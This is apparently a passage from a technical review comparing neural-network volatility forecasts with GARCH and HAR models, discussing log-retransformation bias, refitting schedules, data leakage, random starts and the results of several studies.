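The forecast $e^f$ is always positive, and the slope of the loss, $1 - y\,e^{-f}$, is zero when the forecast equals the proxy.

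*Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* trained a linear model with 18 predictors in this way. Its QLIKE was only 0.0005 lower than that of ordinary least squares on the logarithm of variance (p = 0.84). The least-squares forecasts included a correction for the bias from converting logarithms back to variances.

### Bias from logarithms

Researchers often train networks on the logarithm of variance because it is less skewed. The network then forecasts the average logarithm, and exponentiating this gives a variance forecast that is too low. If the error in the logarithm is normal with standard deviation $s$, the forecast is too low by a factor of

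$$e^{-s^2/2}$$

For $s = 0.5$ the factor is 0.88, which adds 0.008 to the expected QLIKE. For $s = 1$ it is 0.61, which adds 0.149. The bias favours GARCH, which forecasts the variance itself. Some studies do not correct it. *More Mentions, Less Information?*, for example, reports QLIKE for uncorrected exponentiated forecasts, though only as a secondary measure.

A method called smearing removes most of the bias. The researcher exponentiates the past errors of the log forecasts, averages them, and multiplies the new forecast by that average. The average may include only errors known on the forecast date, so a five-day forecast cannot use errors from the last four days. In *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, smearing lowered the average QLIKE of both linear regression and XGBoost by 0.009 to 0.038. A similar correction raised the QLIKE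 of GARCH and GJR forecasts by about 0.006, so symmetry is not a reason to apply it to every model.

Forecasts can also be too low for other reasons. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained networks with HAR and other models on 50 assets. Several networks had a lower squared error than a HAR model fitted to logarithms but a higher QLIKE, because their forecasts were lower. At a one-day horizon, the best network's QLIKE was 1.6% below that HAR model's. This advantage disappeared after Brini adjusted the level of every model's forecasts, so it came mostly from the level of the network's forecasts and not from better prediction of changes in volatility.

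### Different refitting schedules

Networks take much longer to fit than HAR, so researchers often train the network once but refit HAR every day. This favours HAR if the relationship between past and future volatility changes.

Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, argue that earlier studies refitted HAR too rarely. They measured HAR's accuracy on 1,445 American stocks from 2016 to 2021 with many combinations of training window and refitting frequency. Daily refitting gave the lowest errors, and even refitting every two days made the forecasts noticeably worse. The best training windows were about two and a half to four years long.

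Audrino and Chassot then compared HAR with four machine learning methods on 460 days from January 2022 to November 2023. They refitted HAR every day on the previous 630 days. The machine learning models could use 100 past values of realized variance instead of HAR's three averages, but they were fitted only once, on data from 2016 to 2020, with settings chosen on data from 2021. All models forecast the logarithm of realized variance.

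The table shows results without the VIX. The last column gives the percentage of stocks for which the 95% model confidence set under QLIKE included the model.

| Model | Mean squared error of logarithms | Mean QLIKE | Median QLIKE | In confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, ordinary least squares | 0.425 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 22.1% |
| HAR, weighted least squares | 0.432 | 0.314 | 0.240 | 73.1% |
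| Lasso | 0.432 | 0.341 | 0.266 | 20.0% |
| Random forest | 0.451 | 0.350 | 0.270 | 25.4% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.274 | 22.8% |
| Feed-forward network | 0.559 | 0.477 | 0.310 | 14.6% |

The network did worst on every measure. Adding the VIX as a predictor lowered its median QLIKE to 0.294 but raised the mean to 0.571, so it must have forecast some stocks very badly. Results were similar for the 27 stocks from the Dow Jones index and the 69 from the Nasdaq-100. Audrino and Chassot also estimated that, before trading costs, investors who aim for constant volatility would pay 3.22% of their wealth for the forecasts from HAR with weighted least squares and 2.80% for the network's.

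Part of the network's disadvantage may come from forecasting in logarithms, because the QLIKE formula uses the exponentiated forecasts with no bias correction. This affects HAR too, but less, because its errors are smaller. If the errors were normal, the bias would add about 0.016 to QLIKE at HAR's median error and 0.026 at the network's. The difference of 0.010 would account for a sixth of the 0.060 gap in median QLIKE between the network and HAR fitted by ordinary least squares.

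The refitting schedule is a more serious problem. By the end of the test period, the network's training data were almost three years old, while HAR's included the previous day. The study shows that a carefully fitted HAR is hard to beat with a network trained once, but it does not show how the two compare when both are refitted on the same schedule.

Audrino and Chassot chose this design for practical reasons. On Apple's shares, refitting HAR 460 times took 1.8 seconds, while tuning and fitting the network once took 24.5 seconds. Tuning and fitting the network every day for every stock would take about six months on the same computer. They also criticise an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which refitted both HAR and its machine learning models every 250 days and found that the machine learning models performed better. They consider this unfair to HAR because refitting it more often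 takes very little computing time. Equal schedules are better for comparing architectures, but someone choosing a model to use should compare each on the best schedule their computing resources allow.

It is also puzzling that refitting HAR every second day did so much harm. Two regressions fitted one day apart on 630-day windows share all but one of their observations, so their coefficients should be almost identical. Lee and Kayaki refitted all their models only every 250 days, and HAR still had the lowest loss in every market, although its competitors there were GARCH models.

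*Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* follows up on this work by giving linear regression and XGBoost the same 18 predictors and refitting both every month. It forecasts variance over the next five days from 2020 to 2026. With a rolling window of 1,008 days, XGBoost's QLIKE was 0.088 higher than linear regression's. With an expanding window that starts in 2004, it was still higher, but only by 0.013, so most of linear regression's advantage depended on the short window.

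The training window limits how high a decision tree can forecast, because trees forecast averages of past outcomes and so cannot go much beyond the highest value in their training data. For a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the highest annualised variance was 0.14 in the rolling window and 0.97 in the expanding window, which included the 2008 crisis. During the crash of March 2020, the variance over the five days following March 12 was 0.76, which a tree trained on the rolling window could not have forecast.

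| Forecast on March 12, 2020 | Rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Linear regression | 5.04 | 1.49 |

With the rolling window, linear regression was also far off, but it forecast too high. QLIKE was about 1.0 for linear regression and 9.5 for XGBoost. A network may have the same difficulty as the trees if its units level off at extreme inputs.

The evidence that the longer window helped XGBoost more than linear regression is not strong. 2020 accounts for 76.5% of the effect, and the daily differences have a first-order autocorrelation of 0.97. After a Holm correction, the p-value is 0.0497 with four lags in the standard error, but 0.25 with ten and 0.51 with 43. Still, the example shows that a window chosen to suit HAR can be too short for a flexible model, so each model should have its own window, chosen on validation data.

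A network can be refitted from its previous estimates instead of from scratch. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (2026) does this every 21 days, with 1,000 passes through the data for the first fit and 300 for each later one. Over 460 test days, this would take about as much computation as seven full fits, compared with 460 for a full fit every day. Repeating the search for the best settings would add to that.

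### Information from the future

Leakage means that information from the test period enters the training or the forecasts. It usually favours the network, because networks involve more preprocessing and tuning than GARCH.

Scaling can easily leak information from the test period. Suppose a researcher rescales variance to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the whole sample, and the network's output has the same limits. If the test period contains a crash far worse than any in the training data, the network can forecast variance that high only because the scaling used test data. Sitaula and Opitz avoid this leakage by calculating the mean and standard deviation for scaling from training data only.

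Smoothing the data can be worse. Some studies of stock prices remove noise from the whole price series before training and testing, so the network only has to predict a smoothed series. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this can lower the reported error for the S&P 500 by 10 to 20 index points, when a fair test would give an error of about 55. For volatility, a moving average centred on each day would have a similar effect, because it includes later days. Researchers can smooth the inputs using only past data, but should score forecasts against the original proxy.

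Long horizons create a less obvious leak, because a 22-day target from the last day of the training period covers the first 22 days of the test period. Leaving a gap between the two periods prevents this. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* drops the five days before its validation period because its targets cover five days.

Tuning on the test period is also a form of leakage. Sitaula and Opitz describe searching 27 combinations of training settings for each network and judging them on validation data. Suppose someone instead chose the best of 27 networks on the test data, and all 27 were exactly as good as GARCH. If their Diebold-Mariano statistics were independent, the winner's would average about 2.0, enough for significance. With a more realistic correlation of 0.8, it would average about 0.9, still a considerable bias toward the network.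 Choosing among GARCH variants by their test results biases the comparison toward GARCH in the same way.

### Pretrained networks

A time series foundation model is a large network trained on many series from different fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. However, its training data may already contain information about the series used to test it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the test series was in the training data, from indirect leakage, where closely related series were. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of indirect leakage, since it disrupted financial series around the world at the same time. A network trained on European share prices from March 2020 has information about American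 volatility in that month.

GARCH and HAR have no such advantage because they are estimated only on earlier days. Brini's comparison uses data from 2009 or 2015 to January 2026, most of which were public before developers released the networks. This makes the best network's narrow lead harder to interpret, though it does not prove that leakage occurred.

Only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be absent from its training data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) adds that even when tested on such data, a model can be familiar with the series from pretraining. That familiarity is legitimate when the goal is to forecast the S&P 500, because HAR also learns from the index's past. It is a problem only for the claim that the network can forecast assets it has never seen.

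### Random starts

Reporting only the best of many runs favours the network, because its forecasts vary with its random starting weights, while GARCH's hardly change from one fit to the next.

Sitaula and Opitz trained every network configuration 30 times. Their naive forecast of the S&P 500 had a typical error of 53.16 index points. For one kind of recurrent network, which reads the input days in sequence, the best of 180 runs had an error of 52.99, but no configuration averaged below 56.16. Reporting only the best run would have made the network look better than the naive forecast, even though it was usually worse.

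Choosing a training run by its validation loss is fair, because a forecaster could do the same in practice. Researchers should then repeat the whole procedure of training and selection several times and report the average and spread of the results.

An ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several runs, reduces the role of luck. Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten runs, which lowered the errors of their two best networks only from 54.06 to 53.90 and from 53.97 to 53.71. Gains are larger when the runs disagree more. An ensemble is a fair competitor if its users would also average several runs, but researchers should not present its result as that of a single network.

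The best way to average the networks' forecasts depends on the loss. QLIKE is convex in the logarithm of the forecast, so if a researcher averages the logarithms, the ensemble's loss on any day is never higher than the average loss of its members. If the researcher averages the variances instead, it can be higher. Suppose realized variance is 1 and two networks forecast 3 and 9, with an average loss of 0.870. Averaging the variances gives a forecast of 6 and a loss of 0.958, while averaging the logarithms gives a forecast of 5.2 and a loss of 0.840. Averaging the logarithms also produces lower forecasts than averaging the variances, so it may need its own bias correction.

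### Short test periods

A short test period favours neither model directly, but it makes a true difference hard to detect and exaggerates the differences that reach significance. In the worked example with autocorrelated days, the network's true advantage was 0.015. With only 250 test days, the standard error would be 0.017 and the test would detect the advantage about 14% of the time. To be significant, the measured average gain would have to exceed 0.034, more than twice the true value.

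A short test period may also cover only one kind of market. Audrino and Chassot's 460 days include nothing like March 2020. In *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, starting the test in 2021 instead of 2020 would have cut the estimated benefit of the longer window for XGBoost, relative to linear regression, from 0.075 to 0.021.

Regular refitting allows a longer test period, because each day can serve first as a test day and later as training data. In Christensen and colleagues' data, starting the test after the first 1,000 days would give 3,257 test days instead of 847. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of detecting the network's advantage from 36% to 88%. But the early forecasts would come from a network trained on little data, so its true advantage might be smaller.

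## What have comparisons of neural networks with GARCH and HAR found?

Neural networks often forecast volatility better than GARCH, especially when they use intraday data. At a one-day horizon, their average loss is usually a few percent lower than HAR's, and sometimes no lower. The much larger gains over HAR at a one-month horizon, found with many extra predictors, come mainly from one study with a short test period.

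### A contest among 330 models

*A forecast comparison of volatility models* (2005), by Hansen and Lunde, is a good example of a careful comparison, although it included no neural networks. Hansen and Lunde tested whether any of 330 ARCH-type models could beat GARCH(1,1), and scored the forecasts out of sample against realized variance. Because they compared so many models, they used White's Reality Check and Hansen's test for superior predictive ability instead of a separate Diebold-Mariano test for each one.

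For the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar, there was no evidence that any model beat GARCH(1,1). For IBM shares, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than asymmetric models, which give price falls more weight than rises. The difference makes sense because exchange rates, unlike shares, are symmetric. A fall in the mark is a rise in the dollar, so there is no obvious reason why one direction should raise volatility more.

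The exchange-rate test did not reject its null hypothesis, so it does not show that GARCH(1,1) was the best of the 330 models. The Reality Check could not separate good models from bad ones in the study's data, which supports Hansen's criticism of it.

ARCH-type models all forecast from past returns, so the comparison mostly tested the form of the equation. Comparisons that involve neural networks usually also give the models different information, which makes the results harder to interpret.

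### Twenty-nine Dow stocks

Christensen and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of networks with HAR in the *Journal of Financial Econometrics*, online in 2022 and in print in 2023. A preprint posted in 2026 is dated May 2022, so it is not new evidence. The data cover 29 stocks from the Dow Jones index from January 2001 to December 2017, and the 847 test days start in about August 2014. The comparison does not include a GARCH model.

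They tested four network shapes. The smallest has one layer of two units, and each larger network adds another layer in front, first of 4 units, then 8, then 16. For each shape, they reported the forecast from whichever of 100 copies did best on the validation data, and the average forecast of the best ten.

Every model was run with two sets of predictors. The small set contains only HAR's three averages of past realized variance. The large set adds nine more:

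- the volatility implied by the stock's option prices
- whether the company announced earnings that day
- the stock's return over the past week
- the change in its trading volume
- the VIX
- the squared return of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index
- an index of US business conditions
- the change in the three-month US interest rate
- an index of uncertainty about economic policy

The table shows squared error relative to the original HAR with three predictors, averaged across stocks. A value of 0.95 means the error was 5% lower. The log HAR is the same kind of regression with variances in logarithms, and the elastic net is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and can set some to zero. A random forest averages many decision trees. The networks are averages of ten copies.

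| Model | 3 predictors, day | 3 predictors, week | 3 predictors, month | 12 predictors, day | 12 predictors, week | 12 predictors, month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR regression | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 1.037 | 1.290 |
| Log HAR | 0.995 | 1.091 | 1.052 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Elastic net | 0.999 | 1.019 | 1.111 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 1.107 |
| Random forest | 1.020 | 0.959 | 1.019 | 0.901 | 0.796 | 0.604 |
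| Network, two layers | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.786 |
| Network, four layers | 0.990 | 1.011 | 1.068 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.964 |

With three predictors, all eight networks had a lower one-day error than HAR, by 1% to 5%. HAR used the same inputs, so the gain must come from something other than extra information, such as the networks' non-linear form or the averaging. The estimated gain is conservative in one respect, because the networks were trained once while HAR was refitted on a rolling window.

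With twelve predictors, the two-layer network's one-day error was 11.5% lower than the original HAR's. The log HAR achieved most of this gain with the same predictors, with an error 9.9% lower than the original HAR's. In a direct comparison, the network's error was only 1.7% lower than the log HAR's.

The results differ at longer horizons. At one month, a plain linear regression with twelve predictors did 29% worse than the three-predictor HAR, and shrinking its coefficients with the elastic net did not fix this. The random forest's error was 40% below HAR's. Even against the log HAR with the same twelve predictors, the random forest's error was 31% lower and the two-layer network's was 9% lower. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the random forest and the networks capture more of volatility's slow decay, because their fitted monthly values stay correlated for longer than HAR's.

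These monthly gains are large, but the 847 test days contain only 38 non-overlapping months, and the 29 stocks share the same market-wide shocks.

### How strong are the test results?

Christensen and colleagues ran a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test for each stock and each ordered pair of models. Their 22 models gave 462 tests per stock for each horizon and set of predictors, and they did not correct for multiple testing. For each pair, they reported whether the test rejected equal accuracy for more than half of the 29 stocks at the 10%, 5% or 1% level.

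This majority rule gives some protection against luck. If a network and HAR were equally good, and the test statistics of any two stocks had a correlation of 0.5, the test would reject equal accuracy at the 1% level for more than half of the stocks in fewer than one sample in 1,000. Networks with twelve predictors passed the 1% threshold against the original HAR at the one-day horizon, but those with three often passed only the 5% or 10% threshold.

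So the one-day result with twelve predictors is unlikely to be due to chance, even without a formal correction. But it reflects both the networks themselves and their nine extra predictors, which the original HAR lacked. The 90% model confidence sets, computed for each stock, also favour the networks over HAR. With twelve predictors, the sets included the networks for around 80% of the stocks and HAR for between 20% and 40%, but they also included the log HAR at a high rate.

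The networks did worse against HAR in two checks with shorter training periods. Training on 2,000 days instead of 2,964 extends the test period to about 2,035 days. With three predictors, seven of the eight networks then had a higher error than HAR, by up to 14%. With twelve predictors, six did, by up to 20%. The paper describes its checks as broadly in line with the main results, but that does not fit these figures.

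Infrequent retraining may be part of the reason, since the networks had gone eight years without it by the end of the longer test period, but it cannot be the whole explanation. When trained on only 1,000 days, the networks went even longer without retraining, yet with three predictors their errors were 10% to 17% below HAR's. That test period included the 2008 crisis, when the original HAR did badly. Ridge regression, a linear model that uses the same three inputs but shrinks the coefficients, had errors 13.5% below HAR's. The best network improved on ridge regression by only about 3%.

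The choice of test dates therefore matters as much as the choice of model, and so does averaging forecasts from several copies of a network. With 2,000 training days and twelve predictors, the best single copy of the smallest network had an error 5% above HAR's, while the average forecast of ten copies had an error 7% below HAR's.

Christensen and colleagues also report no results for QLIKE, which matters because they trained the networks on squared error. When Audrino and Chassot scored with QLIKE and refitted HAR daily, the network trained once did worst. The closest Christensen and colleagues come to using a second loss is a test of value-at-risk forecasts at the 5% level. In that test, the networks' average loss ranged from 1.5% lower to 1.9% higher than HAR's with three predictors, and from 3.5% lower to 1% higher with twelve.

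### A network that corrects a HAR forecast

A network does not have to replace HAR. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* keeps a fitted HAR forecast and trains a network to adjust it using data from other stock markets. The forecast is

$$\hat y = s\left[s^{-1}(\hat y_{\text{HAR}}) + c\right], \qquad s(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

where $c$ is the network's correction and the function $s$ keeps the forecast positive. Training starts from $c = 0$, so the network begins as an exact copy of HAR and moves away only if this improves the fit. The correction can never exceed one percentage point of daily volatility. That limit is loose, because average volatility in the eight markets is only 0.6% to 0.8%, so the starting point probably matters more than the limit.

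The data are daily price ranges for eight stock indices in America, Europe and Asia from March 2013 to September 2026, with about four years of test days. The reported forecasts are averages over five random starts. The table shows average losses for one-day forecasts.

| Model | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.1615 | 0.3668 |
| HAR with all markets' averages | 0.1647 | 0.3840 |
| HAR with other markets' latest values | 0.1669 | 0.3760 |
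| Graph network | 0.1851 | 0.4007 |
| Recurrent graph network | 0.1650 | 0.3642 |
| Attention network without HAR | 0.1627 | 0.3563 |
| Attention network correcting HAR | 0.1588 | 0.3534 |

The corrected forecast improved on HAR by 1.7% in squared error and 3.7% in QLIKE. At a horizon of 22 days the gains were 1.1% and 2.2%. At five days the squared errors were almost identical. None of the other three networks beat HAR on squared error at any horizon. Two of them include a HAR component, but it is trained together with the network instead of being kept fixed.

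After a Holm correction, the gain in one-day squared error was significant in five of the eight markets (the S&P 500 and the four European indices). The five-day gain was not significant in any market, and the 22-day gain was significant only in Hong Kong. The correction accounts for testing against six competitors in each market, but not for testing in eight markets. Applying Holm's method again across the markets would leave only the results for London, Paris and Stockholm significant.

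All three are European, probably because American trading continues for hours after European exchanges close, so the American range for the same date reflects news that is missing from a European HAR model's data. The two linear models with foreign data could use that news too, but their average squared errors were higher than HAR's, perhaps because neither shrinks its coefficients. Even so, at the one-day horizon the network was not significantly better than either of them on squared error in any market. On QLIKE, it was significantly better than one of them in four markets and the other in three.

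Starting from HAR also made the network's error vary much less between random starts. Across the five starts, the standard deviation of its one-day squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.013 for the recurrent graph network and 0.037 for the graph network. The gain over HAR was 0.0027, so a single run of either graph network would not be enough to measure an improvement of that size.

The comparison may still favor the network, because none of the models' coefficients were re-estimated during the four test years and HAR would have taken the least computation to update. The gain had modest practical value, worth 0.08 to 0.09 percentage points of return a year to an investor who adjusts daily exposure to the forecast.

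### A network that uses only daily returns

To find out whether GARCH has the wrong equation, a network should use the same daily returns as GARCH. The difficulty is that GARCH's equation also includes past variances, which nobody observes. *Nonparametric GARCH* solves this by repetition:

1. Start with the same variance for every day.
2. Train a network to predict each squared return from recent returns and the current estimates of recent variances.
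3. Use the network's output as the new variance estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to eight times in all, until the estimates settle.

The network was fitted to 2,011 daily returns for each of eight large American companies and tested on 502 days in 2024 and 2025. The variance proxy was the sum of squared five-minute returns plus the squared overnight return, so it covered the same hours as the forecasts.

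The network had the lowest average QLIKE, but the differences were small. A version of the network that gives recent days more weight averaged 2.28 across the eight stocks, compared with 2.30 for GARCH, 2.28 for EGARCH and 2.31 for GJR. The paper reports no test of whether the differences are significant, and it does not include HAR.

The unweighted network's largest gains over GARCH were for Nike, Target and Starbucks, with QLIKE lower by about 0.16 each. It did worse than GARCH for Union Pacific and slightly worse for 3M. The three stocks with large gains also had by far the largest squared errors, which suggests that a few extreme days strongly affected the results. A single move of about 23% would be enough to produce GARCH's mean squared error of 597 for Nike.

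The choice of stocks also favoured the network. The authors fitted GARCH-type models to companies in the S&P 100 and picked the eight whose standardised returns showed the strongest remaining dependence, measured by the BDS statistic. They used only data from before the test period, so the selection introduces no look-ahead bias. But GARCH-type models had left the most unexplained in these stocks, so the gain for a typical stock may be smaller.

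The paper's simulations show that such a network needs a lot of data. When trained on 8,000 days, it had a lower error than GARCH, EGARCH and GJR in all five designs where the true variance equation was non-linear. When trained on 2,000 days, it beat all three in only two of those designs. Eight thousand trading days is more than 30 years, and the paper's test on real data had about 2,000 days. When the simulated data came from one of the three GARCH-type models, the correct model easily beat the others.

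Better data improved the forecasts more than changing the model did. In a separate test on 155 days, training the same network on realized variance instead of squared returns lowered its average QLIKE from 2.76 to 2.60. Adding implied volatility and the VIX lowered it further, to 2.42. When the network and kernel regression, an older smoothing method, used the same data, their QLIKE differed by only 0.01 with realized variance alone and 0.06 with implied volatility and the VIX added.

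### Null results

Ranco (2026), in *Do econophysics-inspired inputs improve neural covariance forecasting?*, took unusual care to prevent leakage and found no significant gain over HAR. The task was to forecast the whole covariance matrix of 29 American stocks, which contains each stock's variance and the covariance of every pair. The loss extends QLIKE to matrices. With $N$ stocks, a forecast matrix $H$ and a realized covariance matrix $RC$, it is

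$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\log\det H + \mathrm{tr}\left(H^{-1}RC\right)\right]$$

For a single stock this is the shorter form of QLIKE, $\log h + y/h$.

Ranco divided the data into 11 rounds. In each, the models were trained on 189 days, tuned on the next 42 and tested on the following 21. HAR and the networks were refitted on the same dates and used the same estimate of the correlations, so the comparison isolates the variance forecasts. To check for leakage, Ranco replaced all data from the first test day onward with absurd values and confirmed that the first round's training did not change.

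| Model | Matrix QLIKE | Spread across three random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance of past returns | 0.4924 | – |
| Best estimator based on past averages | 0.3814 | – |
| HAR | 0.3239 | – |
| Feed-forward network | 0.3187 | 0.0008 |
| Recurrent network | 0.3186 | 0.0002 |

The feed-forward network was significantly better than every estimator based on past averages, with Holm-adjusted p-values below 0.001. Its advantage over HAR was only 0.0052, with an adjusted p-value of 0.151. HAR did better than this network on a second loss, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix (6.30 against 6.48, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.016). The inputs borrowed from physics, which were the paper's original subject, had no detectable effect.

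The adjusted p-value implies an unadjusted one-sided p-value of about 0.08. The corresponding 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.012 in the network's favour to 0.002 in HAR's. The study had 231 test days and only 189 training days per round, so it could easily have missed a small advantage. The spread across random starts was much smaller than the difference, so an unlucky start does not explain the result.

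Pretrained networks have had similar results. In Brini's comparison, the best network slightly outperformed HAR at the one-day horizon, but adjusting the level of every model's forecasts eliminated this advantage.

### The studies side by side

The results in this table are for one-day forecasts.

| Study | Information for the new model | Benchmark | Loss | Correction for multiple tests | Result |
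|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lunde | Daily returns, no networks | GARCH(1,1) | Several | Reality Check and Hansen's test | Not beaten on the exchange rate, beaten on IBM |
| Christensen and colleagues, small set | Three averages of realized variance | HAR | Squared error | None for pairwise tests, plus a 90% confidence set | Networks 1% to 5% better |
| Christensen and colleagues, large set | Nine more predictors | Original HAR | Squared error | As above | Networks 6% to 12% better, but the best only 1.7% better than log HAR |
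| Audrino and Chassot | 100 past values of realized variance | HAR, refitted daily | QLIKE and squared error of logarithms | 95% confidence set for each stock | Network worse |
| *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* | Price ranges in eight markets | HAR | Squared error and QLIKE | Holm across six competitors, plus a 90% confidence set | 1.7% and 3.7% better |
| *Nonparametric GARCH* | Daily returns | GARCH, EGARCH and GJR | QLIKE and squared error | No tests reported | Lowest average QLIKE by a small margin |
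| Ranco | Intraday returns of 29 stocks | HAR | Matrix QLIKE | Holm across six competitors | Slightly better, not significant |

### The case for networks

The best argument for networks is that they have beaten HAR even when both used the same inputs and the refitting schedule put the networks at a disadvantage. Christensen and colleagues did little tuning and never retrained their networks, so a forecaster with more computing power might do better. In *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, the gain from the corrected HAR forecast also remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, at least for one-day forecasts in some markets.

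Networks also have an advantage when there are many predictors. Adding nine variables to a linear regression may make its monthly forecasts much worse, as happened with the Dow stocks. A network or a random forest can use the same variables without the forecaster having to know which ones matter or in what form. The largest reported gains are with many predictors, although the random forest did better than the networks at the one-month horizon.

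### The case for linear models

A network may beat GARCH because it uses intraday data, which were enough for HAR to beat GARCH easily in Lee and Kayaki's study. Networks' gains over HAR are much smaller, and they fall further when the linear model is built as carefully as the network. Taking logarithms removed most of the one-day gain with twelve predictors, and shrinking the coefficients removed most of the gain in the test period that included 2008.

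Networks can also do much worse than HAR. On the Dow stocks with three predictors, cutting the training period to 2,000 days raised the three-layer network's error from 5% below HAR's to 5% above it, and the four-layer network's from 1% below to 14% above. The graph networks' results depended heavily on their random initialization, whereas HAR has none and is quick to refit. For a one-day forecast from past realized variance alone, a gain of a few percent may not be worth the risk of a much worse forecast.

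Neither the studies that favor networks nor those that favor HAR have yet run the comparison that would settle which forecasts better. It would give a network and a log HAR with shrunken coefficients the same predictors, refit each on the best schedule that computing time allows, correct both for bias, and score them with QLIKE over a period that includes at least one crisis. The networks' largest gains, at the one-month horizon with many predictors, most need such a replication because they rest on pairwise tests uncorrected for multiple comparisons, a single loss function, and little more than three years of test data.
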